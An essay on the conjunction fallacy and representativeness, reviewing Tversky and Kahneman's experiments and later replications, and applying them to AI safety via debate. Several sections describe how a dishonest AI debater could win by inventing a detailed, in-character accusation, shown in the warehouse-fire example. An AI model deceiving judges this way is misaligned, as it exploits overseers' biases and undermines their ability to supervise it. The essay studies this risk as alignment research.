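# The conjunction fallacy and the pull of detailed stories on people and AI systems that judge debates

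## The conjunction rule and the debate setting

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) named it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, and researchers have argued about it ever since. It matters to anyone who must choose between competing accounts, because a false account full of fitting details may seem more likely than a true one with few.

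The conjunction fallacy matters to AI safety researchers because it could undermine debate, a method for supervising advanced AI systems. In a debate, two systems argue for different answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. If added detail sways judges regardless of the truth, a system could learn to win with detailed falsehoods.

### The conjunction rule

A conjunction is a claim that two or more things are all true, such as "A and B". Under the conjunction rule, a conjunction is never more probable than any of its parts, given the same information:

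P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Counting cases shows why. Two dice can land in 36 equally likely ways, and three of those give a total of ten: 4 and 6, 5 and 5, and 6 and 4. Only 5 and 5 is also a double, so the probability of "a total of ten" is 3/36 and the probability of "a total of ten and a double" is 1/36. An extra condition can remove cases but cannot add any. If it removes none, the two probabilities are equal, as with "a total of ten" and "a total of ten, with both dice showing at least four".

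The rule holds whether or not A and B are independent. It also doesn't require equally likely cases or a repeatable event, so it applies to one defendant's guilt as well as to throws of dice. But both probabilities must be based on the same evidence. New evidence can make "A and B" more probable than B was before, but B's probability will then have risen at least as high.

Longer stories follow the same rule, applied once for each detail. Write P(A2 | A1) for the probability of A2 given that A1 is true. Then

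P(A1 and A2 and ... and An) = P(A1) × P(A2 | A1) × ... × P(An | A1 and ... and An−1)

Suppose a story has ten details, and each has a probability of 0.9 given that the earlier ones are true. A listener could reasonably believe each detail as it comes, but the probability that all ten are true is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If each detail has a probability of 0.7 instead, the probability that all ten are true is below 0.03.

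Each factor in this product is a conditional probability, so some details lower the total much more than others. If a story already has a man driving to the station, adding "he sat in a car" doesn't make it less probable, while adding "he sat in a red car" makes it a good deal less probable. An entry on the rationality forum LessWrong, *burdensome details*, describes the fall in probability as exponential. That is right when every detail lowers the probability by a similar factor, but too strong when the later details nearly follow from the earlier ones.

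### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman ran the best-known test of whether people follow the conjunction rule. They gave 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia a short description of an imaginary woman, which began "Linda is 31 years old, single, outspoken and very bright." It said she had majored in philosophy, and that as a student she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then marked which statement was more probable, "Linda is a bank teller" or "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement."

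The longer statement won 85% of the choices. Half the students saw the two statements in the opposite order, which made no difference.

The conjunction rule means that the longer statement cannot be more probable than the shorter one. If five of a hundred women who match the sketch are bank tellers, then at most five are bank tellers active in the feminist movement, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the students' choice to how closely the longer statement resembles the description of Linda, though critics have questioned whether the choice is really an error.

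Tversky and Kahneman had also run a less direct version, in which people ranked a list of eight statements. Some people saw both critical statements in one list, while others saw only the conjunction or only its parts. The researchers used the term "conjunction fallacy" only when people compared the two claims directly and ranked the longer one higher. When the reversal appeared only between separate groups, they called it a "conjunction error". They had expected people to follow the rule when they could compare the statements directly, and were surprised that the rankings were about the same in both designs.

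Extra detail does not always produce the fallacy. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman (2011) compares the Linda problem with the question of whether it is more probable that Mark has hair or that Mark has blond hair. The two problems have the same logical structure, but Kahneman says people don't commit the fallacy in the second because blondness adds detail without making a better story.

### Probability, plausibility, coherence and credibility

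Much of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish four things. Suppose a colleague arrives an hour late and explains that the 8:10 train broke down outside the tunnel, the driver restarted it twice, and she then ran from the station.

The probability of her account is the chance that all of it is true, which is no higher than the chance that the train broke down. Plausibility is how likely the account feels to the person hearing it, and the longer version may well feel likelier than just "the train broke down". Coherence is how well the parts fit together and explain one another. In her account, the breakdown explains the restarts, and the delay explains the running. Credibility is how much her listeners trust the colleague herself. If she has blamed the same train three times this month, they may trust her less but still find the story just as coherent.

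Other writers define these terms a little differently. *Coherence and probability in legal evidence* (Dahlman and Mackor, 2019) sets out a psychological model of jurors' reasoning in which coherence consists of consistency, completeness and plausibility. Plausibility here means agreement with what the juror already knows about the world.

Coherence can be a good reason to believe a story under some conditions. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, define a coherent story as one that fits together well, and they tie the value of coherence to reports from independent, partly reliable sources. If three strangers separately mention the breakdown, the restarts and the crowd running from the station, the fit between their reports is some evidence that the story is true. When one debater tells all three parts, the reports are not independent, because she could have invented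 them together.

### How AI debate works

Developers train many AI systems partly on human ratings of their output. This method fails when the work is too difficult for people to rate. To address this, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed having a second system point out what is wrong with the first one's answer.

In its basic form, the game has two AI debaters and one judge. Each debater answers the same question, and the two take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum. Over many rounds, training shifts each debater towards whatever has won before. After training, developers can ask a debater for an answer without running a debate, so the verdicts serve mainly as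 a training signal.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater has a reason to bring up whatever would hurt the other's case, so the judge does not have to think of the passport.

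The method is based on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to make a false answer consistent with all the surrounding facts, while an opponent only needs to expose one flaw. In another example, the debaters can see a photograph and the judge cannot. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat and points to its green eye. Bob, who claims it shows a dog, has to say the eye is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of the small rectangle she has marked, so Bob needs another lie.

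Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical question and offered two kinds of early support, the first of which is a theorem. A judge who can only check a proposed answer can settle the questions in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, a suitable judge of the same limited power can settle every question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and also includes problems such as perfect play in a Go game with a limit on turns. But the judge in the proof is an algorithm that evaluates the finished exchange correctly, so the theorem doesn't show that debate works when the judge is a person with a weakness for good stories.

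The other support came from a small experiment with handwritten digits. Two debaters, one honest and one dishonest, saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. The judge identified the right digit 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were random. When the debaters chose the pixels and both had to commit to a digit in advance, the honest one won 88.9% of games. That fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater did not have to commit. However, the debaters could not lie about a pixel, whereas a debater who uses words can assert things that the judge cannot see.

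Later results are mixed. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) reviewed them for the UK government's AI Security Institute and found that debate had improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but not when they had little or no extra information. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), truth had a smaller advantage when language models did the persuading than when people did.

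Buhl and colleagues also list the assumptions that a safety argument based on debate would need. One is that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. A pull towards detailed stories would threaten that assumption, and training would make the damage worse, because debaters would learn to exploit a consistent bias, whereas random errors by the judge would only add noise.

### A detailed falsehood against a hedged truth

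Suppose the question is whether a warehouse fire was an accident. In fact it was: faulty wiring started it.

The honest debater gives a hedged answer, one that states its uncertainty: "Probably, though the maintenance records are incomplete." The dishonest debater answers, "No. Daniel Reyes, the night supervisor, set it. He learned on Monday that the company was about to dismiss him. On Thursday he switched off the alarm panel at 11:25 and lit the packing material by the loading door at 11:40." The judge has not visited the site and cannot question Reyes.

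Researchers often study a more restricted version of this contest. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate short detective mysteries with known solutions. Over six turns, one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and a human judge decided which suspect was guilty. The researchers gave both models the same story and told them not to make up facts. The dishonest debater in the warehouse case has no such rule, so that case represents questions where debaters can invent facts and checking them is hard.

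The conjunction rule does not show that the Reyes story, with its many details, is the less probable answer, because the judge is choosing between "accident" and "not an accident", and neither contains the other. In the Linda problem, one option is contained in the other, so preferring the longer one breaks a law of probability whatever the facts about Linda. A judge who picks the dishonest debater is wrong about the fire but has not necessarily broken any such law. The 85% figure therefore does not estimate how often judges would believe the Reyes story.

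The judge picks an answer, and the story is only one way in which that answer could be true. Suppose that, given everything the judge knows, the probability that someone set the fire is 0.30, and that the story makes four further claims, each with an even chance of being true given the ones before it. The whole story then has a probability of 0.30 × 1/16, or about 0.02. The answer "not an accident" still has a probability of 0.30, because it also covers every version in which someone else lit the fire, or Reyes did so at another hour. The probability of a broad claim is the sum of the probabilities of its versions, provided no two of them can be true together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* gives a simple example, in which the chance that an American country is first to cure Alzheimer's is the chance for North America plus the chance for South America.

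So a judge who marked the answer down for every detail in the story would also be making a mistake. The accident, too, happened at some exact minute through some exact fault, and a full account of it would be just as improbable in advance. If the judge obtained the alarm panel's log and it showed a shutdown at 11:25, that would be new evidence, and the judge would have to change the 0.30. Without the log, the value of the debater's mention of 11:25 depends on what sort of speaker offers such details.

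The conjunction rule does affect the verdict in some cases, including those where the question itself requires several things to be true. A plaintiff in a civil suit, for example, has to establish every element of the claim. In *The Conjunction Problem*, Schwartz and Sober (2017) work through the awkward result that three independent elements, each proven to a probability of 0.6, leave the claim as a whole at 0.216. A debate question can have the same form. If the judge had asked who set the fire, the name Reyes would be part of the answer, and "Reyes set it" cannot be more probable than "someone set it".

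The rule also matters when an answer can be true in only one way. The probability that someone set the fire equals the probability that Reyes did plus the probability that someone else did. If the building was locked and only Reyes had a key, the probability that someone else did it is close to zero, so any reason to doubt that Reyes set the fire is also a reason to doubt that it was arson. If forty people had keys, the honest debater could clear Reyes completely and the judge might still have good reason to suspect one of the others.

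## Details that fit a description

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the Linda result to representativeness, which is how well an outcome matches one's picture of the person, thing or process that would produce it. They had proposed the idea a decade earlier in *Subjective Probability* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1972), where they argued that people judge how likely an uncertain event is by how similar it is to the population it comes from and how well it reflects the process that produces it. For example, six tosses of a fair coin are as likely to land HTHHTH as HHHHHH (1/64 each), but the mixed sequence seems more likely because it looks more like what a fair coin does.

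### From a description to a judgment

Someone who reads the sketch of Linda pictures a politically active woman who is probably a feminist, then compares each option with that picture. "Bank teller" matches it badly, while "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" matches it better because the second half fits. When asked which option is more probable, the reader picks the one that matches better.

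People make this kind of comparison without being asked to. Tversky and Kahneman called it a "natural assessment" and illustrated it with the remark that Woody Allen's aunt had hoped he would be a dentist. Listeners immediately compare Allen with their idea of a dentist, and the mismatch makes the remark mildly funny.

A fitting detail improves the match because resemblance depends partly on how many features two things share. If one simple drawing of a face has eyebrows, adding eyebrows to another makes the two more alike. Likewise, making the bank teller a feminist gives her something in common with Linda as described.

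Resemblance can affect judgments of probability in several ways. Some people may deliberately use it to estimate probability. Others may try to estimate the probability itself but let resemblance influence their answer, and still others may not notice that resemblance and probability differ. Tversky and Kahneman compared this influence to an illusion in which two objects are the same size in a picture but one appears farther away. Viewers see the distant object as larger both in reality and on the page, although they know the difference between real size and size on the page. If that comparison is right, reminding a judge that resemblance is not probability may do little good once resemblance has shifted the estimate.

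### Why a better match can be a smaller class

Resemblance is often a fair guide to frequency. The typical summer day is warm and sunny, and so are most summer days. Resemblance is a poor guide when a feature is typical but very narrow. Tversky and Kahneman asked 105 Stanford undergraduates whether it was more representative for a female Stanford student to weigh between 124 and 125 pounds or more than 135 pounds, and 68% chose the one-pound range. When they asked a different group which women were more numerous, 78% said those above 135 pounds.

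A distinctive feature can also seem representative of a group even though it is rare. Of the same 105 students, 65% said it was more representative of a Hollywood actress to have divorced more than four times than to vote Democratic. In the other group, 83% said that more Hollywood actresses vote Democratic than have divorced that often.

Invented figures show how both answers can be reasonable. Suppose 6% of actresses have divorced more than four times, against 0.1% of other women, while 60% of actresses vote Democratic, against 50% of other women. Repeated divorce seems characteristic of actresses because it is sixty times as common among them as among other women. But an actress is ten times as likely to vote Democratic as to have divorced that often, since probability depends only on the share of actresses who fit each description.

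This is why judgments by representativeness ignore class inclusion, the fact that one class lies wholly inside another. Adding a condition can never make a class larger, but it can make the class fit a description better or worse. A reader who compares Linda with a typical bank teller and then with a typical feminist bank teller is comparing her with two imagined women, and neither image shows that every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

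### Ranking Bill and Linda

Tversky and Kahneman paired Linda with a fictitious man, Bill. He is 34 and "intelligent, but unimaginative, compulsive, and generally lifeless". He was good at mathematics but weak in the humanities. They wrote the sketch to suggest an accountant and to make jazz seem an unlikely hobby. The eight statements about Bill included "Bill is an accountant", "Bill plays jazz for a hobby" and "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz for a hobby".

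Tversky and Kahneman first measured resemblance alone, asking 88 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia to rank the statements by how closely Bill or Linda resembled the typical member of each class. For Bill, 87% ranked the accountant first, then the jazz-playing accountant, then the jazz player. For Linda, 85% ranked the feminist above the feminist bank teller, and the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman saw nothing wrong with these rankings, because a combination can resemble Linda more than one of its parts does.

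Other people then ranked the statements by probability. Each person took a direct test for one character, where the list included both the conjunction and its parts, and an indirect test for the other, where the list included either the conjunction or its parts. The table gives the share who committed the conjunction fallacy in the direct test, which means they ranked the conjunction above the part that fit the description less well.

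| Group | Bill | Linda |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates with no background in statistics | 92% | 89% |
| Graduate and medical students who had taken statistics | 86% | 90% |
| Doctoral students in decision science | 83% | 85% |

The overall rate was 88%. When both the jazz-playing accountant and the jazz player were in the list, the untrained undergraduates gave them average ranks of 2.5 and 4.5, with 1 as the most probable. The indirect tests, in which each student saw only one of the two, gave the same pattern, with averages of 2.3 and 4.5.

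The average ranks for probability and for resemblance correlated at .96 for Bill and .98 for Linda. These correlations are between group averages, so they don't show that each person's two rankings would agree. High correlations are also less surprising than they may seem, because resemblance and probability often go together. The conjunctions provide better evidence, because ranking them by resemblance violates the conjunction rule, and most people still ranked them that way.

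Tversky and Kahneman called the eight-statement list a "subtle" test because nothing in it drew attention to the link between the critical statements. They called the two-statement version of the Linda problem a "transparent" test because it showed participants only the critical statements. In that version, 85% chose the longer statement.

### Physicians, a tennis champion and a policeman

People with expert knowledge also committed the fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman gave clinical problems to 103 internists from the Boston area. One problem described a 55-year-old woman who had a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) ten days after gallbladder surgery. The physicians ranked six possibilities by how likely each was to be among the conditions she experienced. One was hemiparesis (partial paralysis), which is very unusual in such a patient. Another was hemiparesis together with dyspnea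 (shortness of breath), a typical symptom.

In the direct tests, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the pair of symptoms as more probable than the unusual symptom alone, with a range of 73% to 100% across problems. A separate group of 32 Stanford physicians ranked the same lists by how representative each entry was of the patient's condition. The correlation between the representativeness and probability rankings was above .95 in all five problems.

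A physician who took "hemiparesis" to mean hemiparesis alone would not have broken the conjunction rule. To prevent this reading, the instructions said that the patient could have more than one of the conditions. A final question also asked physicians how they had understood a single listed symptom, and 60 of the 62 who received it answered that they had taken it as one symptom among those the patient had. These are self-reports, but they make a simple misreading an unlikely cause of a 91% error rate.

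Tversky and Kahneman also discussed the fallacy with 24 other physicians who had committed it. Some mentioned "the nature of clinical experience", but none defended their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. The physicians' knowledge of embolisms gave them a clear picture of a typical patient, and their rankings followed it.

The details can also fit a famous person's reputation. In October 1980, soon after Björn Borg had won his fifth Wimbledon title, 93 people ranked possible outcomes if he reached the 1981 final. Of these, 72% ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" as more likely than "Borg will lose the first set." Losing a set was out of character for Borg, and adding a win made the outcome fit his reputation again.

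One of the crime problems is closer to an accusation in a debate. Tversky and Kahneman described a policeman as prone to violence and had people judge allegations against him. People ranked the claim that he was involved in the heroin trade as less likely than the claim that he was involved in it and had recently assaulted a suspect. The assault made the combined accusation more believable because it fit the description of him, even though it did nothing to explain the drug dealing. An accuser could therefore make a weak charge more believable by adding another that seems in character for the suspect.

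### When the description is missing or the detail clashes

If the match with the sketch produces the fallacy, the fallacy should disappear when there is no sketch to match. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by describing Linda only as a "31-year-old woman". They published no exact percentage, but almost everyone then ranked "feminist bank teller" as less probable than either "bank teller" or "feminist". The two attributes were the same as before, so the original error must have come from how well feminism fitted the description of Linda.

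Adding a detail that clashes with the rest of a claim makes the claim less plausible. People thought it quite probable that Bill was bored by music. But when the claim was that he was bored by music and played jazz for a hobby, they judged it less probable than either part, as the conjunction rule requires. They also judged it less representative of him.

Only a fairly strong clash has this effect. The stereotypes of a bank teller and a feminist are mildly at odds, yet the fallacy was still common in the Linda problem. A detail that suits the person described can therefore make a claim more plausible even if it clashes slightly with the rest of the claim.

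People think a student is more likely to be in the upper half of the class in both mathematics and physics than in the upper half in one and the lower half in the other. Each half is equally common in each subject, so people must be responding to how the two results go together. Tversky and Kahneman concluded from such cases that no formula using only the plausibility of each part, such as an average or a product, could predict people's judgments. In the warehouse case, an invented detail would help the dishonest debater only if it suited both Reyes and the rest of the story. A claim that he had spent the same evening repairing the sprinklers would probably make the story sound less believable.

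### Arguments, bets and training

Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways of getting people to follow the conjunction rule in the Linda problem. In one attempt, they gave 58 undergraduates an argument for each answer and asked which was more convincing. One argument was that all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers, but Linda might be a bank teller who is not a feminist. The other was that the longer statement is more likely because Linda is more like an active feminist than like a bank teller. Most of the students (65%) chose the argument from resemblance.

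This test most resembles a debate, since the students read a sound argument and an unsound one and chose between them. Most chose the unsound argument, even though the sound one was short and complete. Each side made only one statement and couldn't reply to the other, so the result doesn't show what the students would have chosen if someone had explained what was wrong with the resemblance argument.

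Asking students to bet reduced the error somewhat. Another 60 students read that they could win $10 by betting on an event, and chose between "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller". 56% chose "feminist bank teller", although that bet can never win when a bet on "bank teller" loses. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that the betting question led some students to think about when each bet would pay.

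Real money made no difference in a game where the relation between the options was harder to see. Students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it appeared on successive rolls within 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The options included RGRRR and GRGRRR, which is the same sequence with an extra green at the front. Any series that contains the longer sequence also contains the shorter one, so the shorter one is the better bet. But the longer one has a higher proportion of green, so it looks more like what a mostly green die would produce.

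Among 260 students, 65% chose the longer sequence when the money was real and 62% when it was hypothetical. Only a few students interviewed afterwards had noticed that one sequence contained the other. Tversky and Kahneman then showed 88 other students an argument for each sequence, and 76% chose the sound argument. The same kind of argument had persuaded only about a third of students in the Linda problem. The researchers attributed the difference to the combination of a game of chance and a bet, which encourages people to think about the conditions for winning. Debates about people's motives and conduct are more like the Linda problem than like rolls of a die.

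Training in statistics helped in some tests but not others. Tversky and Kahneman asked 64 social science graduate students, all of whom had taken several statistics courses, to rate the probability of the two Linda statements on a nine-point scale. Only 36% committed the fallacy, compared with 82% of untrained undergraduates who used the same scale. But 85% of the doctoral students in the table above, who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory, committed it with the longer list.

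Interviews suggested a reason. In the transparent test, both trained and untrained people generally noticed that one statement included the other, but the untrained people did not realize that this settled the question. One of them accepted the conjunction rule and then explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Training seems to teach people that the rule overrides their impression, but it doesn't seem to weaken that impression, and people still have to notice that the rule applies.

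A debate gives the judge little help in noticing that a detailed claim contains a simpler one. A judge who hears that Reyes lit the packing material at 11:40 does not usually see the shorter claim, "Reyes set the fire", listed beside it. The indirect tests are therefore a better guide to debate than the transparent ones, and in those tests the doctoral students did no better than the untrained undergraduates. Tversky and Kahneman likewise thought that tests on separate groups might give a more realistic view of everyday reasoning, because people rarely face real problems as a pair of nested claims.

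### Incentives and consultation

Later experimenters found much lower error rates when people were paid for a correct answer and could discuss the problem with others. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave the two-statement Linda problem to 361 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, excluding psychology majors because they might have seen it before. Some students worked alone, while others could discuss the problem in pairs or threes before choosing individually. Some received $2 for filling in the form, whatever they answered. The rest were told that there was a correct answer and that they would earn $4 for choosing it.

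| | No reward for the correct answer | $4 for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58.1% | 33.0% |
| In pairs | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| In threes | 25.6% | 10.4% |

The percentages show the share of students who committed the fallacy. Charness and colleagues concluded that the fallacy is "of no serious concern for economics", because people making important economic decisions usually have money at stake and can consult others.

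The effect of the reward is hard to interpret because the same students also learned that a correct answer existed. That alone might stop someone from treating the question as a request for an opinion. It may also help explain why $4 reduced errors here when $25 had made no difference in the die problem. A student who looks again at the two statements has a good chance of seeing that one contains the other, while the relation between the two colour sequences is easy to miss even with effort.

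Consultation helped, but less than it would if one person's insight always convinced the group. Charness and colleagues calculated that benchmark from the 58.1% error rate of students working alone. If students erred independently at that rate, both members of a pair would be wrong about 33.8% of the time, and all three members of a trio about 19.6% of the time. The actual error rates without a reward were 48.2% in pairs and 25.6% in trios. In 6 of the 47 pairs, only one student answered correctly. In 3 of the 29 trios, one student had the right answer and the other two stayed with the wrong one.

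People who saw the correct answer often but not always persuaded their partners. Those partners had no reason to defend the wrong answer, whereas a dishonest debater wins by defending it. An honest debater who explains the rule would therefore probably achieve a smaller drop than the one from 58.1% to 25.6%.

Charness and colleagues ran further sessions with the word "single" deleted from the description of Linda. The error rate for students working alone without a reward was 35.8%, compared with 58.1% for the full description. This difference was almost as large as the one associated with the reward. Being single may have strengthened the picture of Linda as a feminist.

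### Repeating the Linda problem

Charness and colleagues could not reproduce the 85% figure. They found a rate of 58.1% among students who worked alone without a reward, which is still a majority. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, found that the effect also weakened when they reworded such problems to remove uncertainty that people might expect to reduce by learning more.

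In a larger replication, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,032 people online and registered their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data. They repeated a 2001 study by Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, a collaboration between researchers on opposite sides of the dispute over the fallacy. Each participant read the sketch of Linda and estimated how many of 100 people like her would fit one description. Different groups received different descriptions, so the study tested for a conjunction error by comparing the groups' estimates, and did not ask participants to choose between descriptions directly.

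The average estimate was 9.87 for bank tellers and 18.80 for bank tellers and feminists. The added detail nearly doubled the estimate.

The same participants also read about James, who came from a bohemian family, dropped out of college and travelled to Asia to learn crafts. This time the error did not appear. The average estimate was 18.38 for Republicans and 15.19 for Republicans and artists, a difference that was not statistically significant.

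Chandrashekar and colleagues suggested that the sketch of James fitted an artist less well than the sketch of Linda fitted a feminist. Participants estimated that 58 of 100 people like Linda were feminists, but that only 36 of 100 people like James were artists. This is consistent with representativeness, since a detail that fits less well should raise plausibility less. But the researchers offered this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

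They also asked about the population of the United States, without reference to Linda. The conjunction error did not appear for women in general, which agrees with what Tversky and Kahneman found when they removed the sketch. It did appear for people in general, with average estimates of 8.56% for bank tellers and 11.01% for feminist bank tellers. These answers are hard to rely on because participants put bank tellers at about 21% of women and 10% of men, but less than 9% of people overall. Participants had also just read the sketch of Linda, which may have influenced them.

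### How common the error is

These percentages don't measure how often people make the error in ordinary life. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had designed their problems to produce the error. They chose sketches that fitted one attribute well and another badly, the combination most likely to make the longer claim attractive. Later researchers mostly stayed close to that pattern. Veloz and Sobetska (2024), in *Analyzing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact*, reviewed a sample of experiments from 1983 to 2016 and found that most covered only a narrow part of the possible cases.

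Some evidence suggests that the error isn't only a product of hand-picked problems. According to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, researchers have found it in many populations and tasks, and it does not seem to become less frequent when they use "representative design", drawing problems from a natural environment. Overconfidence does seem to shrink under that design.

Tversky and Kahneman regarded the conjunction error as an extreme symptom of a more general tendency to overestimate the probability of representative outcomes. That tendency doesn't require one option to include the other, so it could also affect a judge choosing between "accident" and "not an accident". It could be much more common than the conjunction error, because a fitting detail may make a claim seem too probable without making it seem more probable than a shorter version of the same claim. Most of the experiments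 recorded only which claim people ranked higher, so they could not detect this smaller shift.

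## Causes, motives and scenarios

A detail can also make a claim more plausible by explaining another part of it. When people think of an event and a possible cause, they immediately judge how strongly the cause would produce the event, just as they compare a person with a stereotype. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that this judgment distorts estimates of how likely the cause and event are to occur together.

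Suppose a dam stands above a village. If the dam broke, the village would almost certainly flood, so the probability of a flood given a break might be 0.95. But if the chance of a break this year is 1 in 1,000, the probability that the dam breaks and the village floods is 0.001 × 0.95, which is less than 1 in 1,000. Someone who is thinking about how likely a break is to cause a flood will tend to overestimate the probability that both happen.

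### Heart attacks and age

Tversky and Kahneman told 115 undergraduates about Mr. F., a random participant in a health survey of adult men in British Columbia. The students chose whether it was more probable that he had had one or more heart attacks, or that he had had one or more heart attacks and was over 55. Fifty-eight percent chose the longer statement, even though they had no sketch of Mr. F. to suggest that he was over 55.

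The researchers tested whether the link between age and heart attacks was responsible by removing it. They told 90 other students about two unrelated men, Mr. F. and Mr. G., and changed the longer statement so that the heart attacks applied to Mr. F. and the age to Mr. G. Each fact was as probable as before, but only 29% chose the longer statement. If students had been averaging the two probabilities, this change would have made no difference.

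Another problem gave stronger evidence against averaging. Peter, a college runner, had a best mile time of 4:06 that season, and 96 Stanford students ranked possible results of his next race by probability. One result was that he would run the second half-mile in under 1:55 and finish the mile in under four minutes. 76% of the students ranked this above one of its two parts, and 48% ranked it above both. An average of two numbers cannot exceed both of them, so averaging cannot explain the 48%. Yet no one ranked a mile under 4:00 as more probable than a mile under 4:06. The students recognized that one result included the other when no causal link distracted them.

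People may also be answering a different question. A commenter on *Conjunction Fallacy*, a LessWrong post about these experiments, suggested that people read "and" as "if" and judge how likely the effect would be given the cause. Tversky and Kahneman had already tested this explanation. They asked 147 students what percentage of the men in the survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. For 65% of the students, the second estimate was higher than the first, and these students' second estimates averaged 45%. A separate group estimated the percentage of men over 55 who had had a heart attack, averaging 59%.

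If the first group had all been answering the "if" question, their average should also have been near 59%. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the high conditional figure acts as an anchor, a starting point that pulls the estimate for the whole claim upward. The averages don't rule out that some students misread the question while others read it correctly but were still influenced by the link.

Small changes to the survey question removed most of the errors. When students first had to estimate the percentage of men over 55, the error rate fell from 65% to 31%. It fell to 25% when they had to say how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11% with both changes. Arguments and bets had reduced the error much less in the Linda problem. Tversky and Kahneman thought the survey questions helped people picture groups of men, one inside the other. The judge of a debate about who set a particular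 fire has no such groups to count.

### A motive for a killing

Mr. P., another invented character, was a meek family man who owned an import-export company, had a conviction for smuggling and was now under police investigation. 171 students ranked four possible findings of the investigation by probability. One finding was that Mr. P. had killed one of his employees, and half the students read a version that added a motive, "to prevent him from talking to the police".

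Students ranked the killing as more probable when it came with a motive, giving it an average rank of 2.90, against 3.17 without one, where 1 was the most probable. Half the students who saw the motive ranked the killing as more likely than Mr. P. being a drug addict, compared with 23% of the others. The version with the motive covers fewer possibilities, because it excludes killing the employee in revenge or self-defence.

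Tversky and Kahneman found the same effect in similar problems and listed three conditions under which adding a motive or cause tends to produce it. The motive or cause must be a reasonable explanation of the act, seem fairly likely on its own, and not be something people would think of anyway. The last condition matters because if people think of the motive as soon as the killing is mentioned, they already have it in mind when they read the short version, and the long version adds little.

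The story about Daniel Reyes, the supervisor whom the dishonest debater accuses of setting the warehouse fire, seems to meet all three conditions. His dismissal would explain the fire, companies dismiss people often enough, and a judge who hears only that the fire was no accident may not think of a resentful supervisor. A claim that he burned the building to impress a visitor would fail the first two conditions.

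### Forecasts and long chains

In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the probability of various events in 1983. Each student saw only one version of each problem, so a conjunction error would appear only in a comparison between groups. In one problem, the first version described a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the second described an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people.

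The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood. A geometric mean limits the influence of a few very high answers. The second version added a cause and narrowed the location, and both changes could only exclude possibilities.

That July, the researchers gave similar problems to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average probability of 0.47%, more than three times as high, to both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension.

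The effect was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption. The average estimate was 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that forecasters who read about a large fall in consumption thought of a price rise unprompted. This guess fits their third condition for motives, but they did not test it separately.

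*Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the forecasters who read only about the suspension of relations could not have taken it to mean "suspension without an invasion", because they never saw the statement that included an invasion. But the comparison doesn't show which group was wrong. Another reader of the post noted that even a forecaster who knew about the bias would be unsure whether to lower the estimate for the detailed scenario or raise the estimate for the simple one.

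Both kinds of mistake seem possible. A forecaster who had never considered how relations might collapse could have put the probability too low, and hearing a realistic way it could happen would be a good reason to raise the estimate. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

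One of their reasons was that scenarios favour outcomes that depend on a series of likely steps. They cited Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) and other work showing that people generally overestimate conjunctions, judging "A and B" to be more probable than P(B) × P(A | B). This is a milder error than the conjunction fallacy. If one step has a probability of 0.9, and a second has a probability of 0.9 once the first has succeeded, the probability that both succeed is 0.81. Someone who puts it at 0.88 has overestimated it but still rates it as less likely than either step.

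Some outcomes can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. Suppose a plan needs seven independent steps to succeed, and each has a 0.9 probability of success. The plan is more likely to fail (0.52) than to succeed (0.48). People who judge by scenarios will still tend to favour success, because they can picture it as a single sequence, while failure could come at any of the seven steps. Similarly, a fire could be an accident in many ways, since a wire, a heater or a cigarette could have started it. An honest debater who argues that it was an accident may have no single sequence to describe until someone finds the cause.

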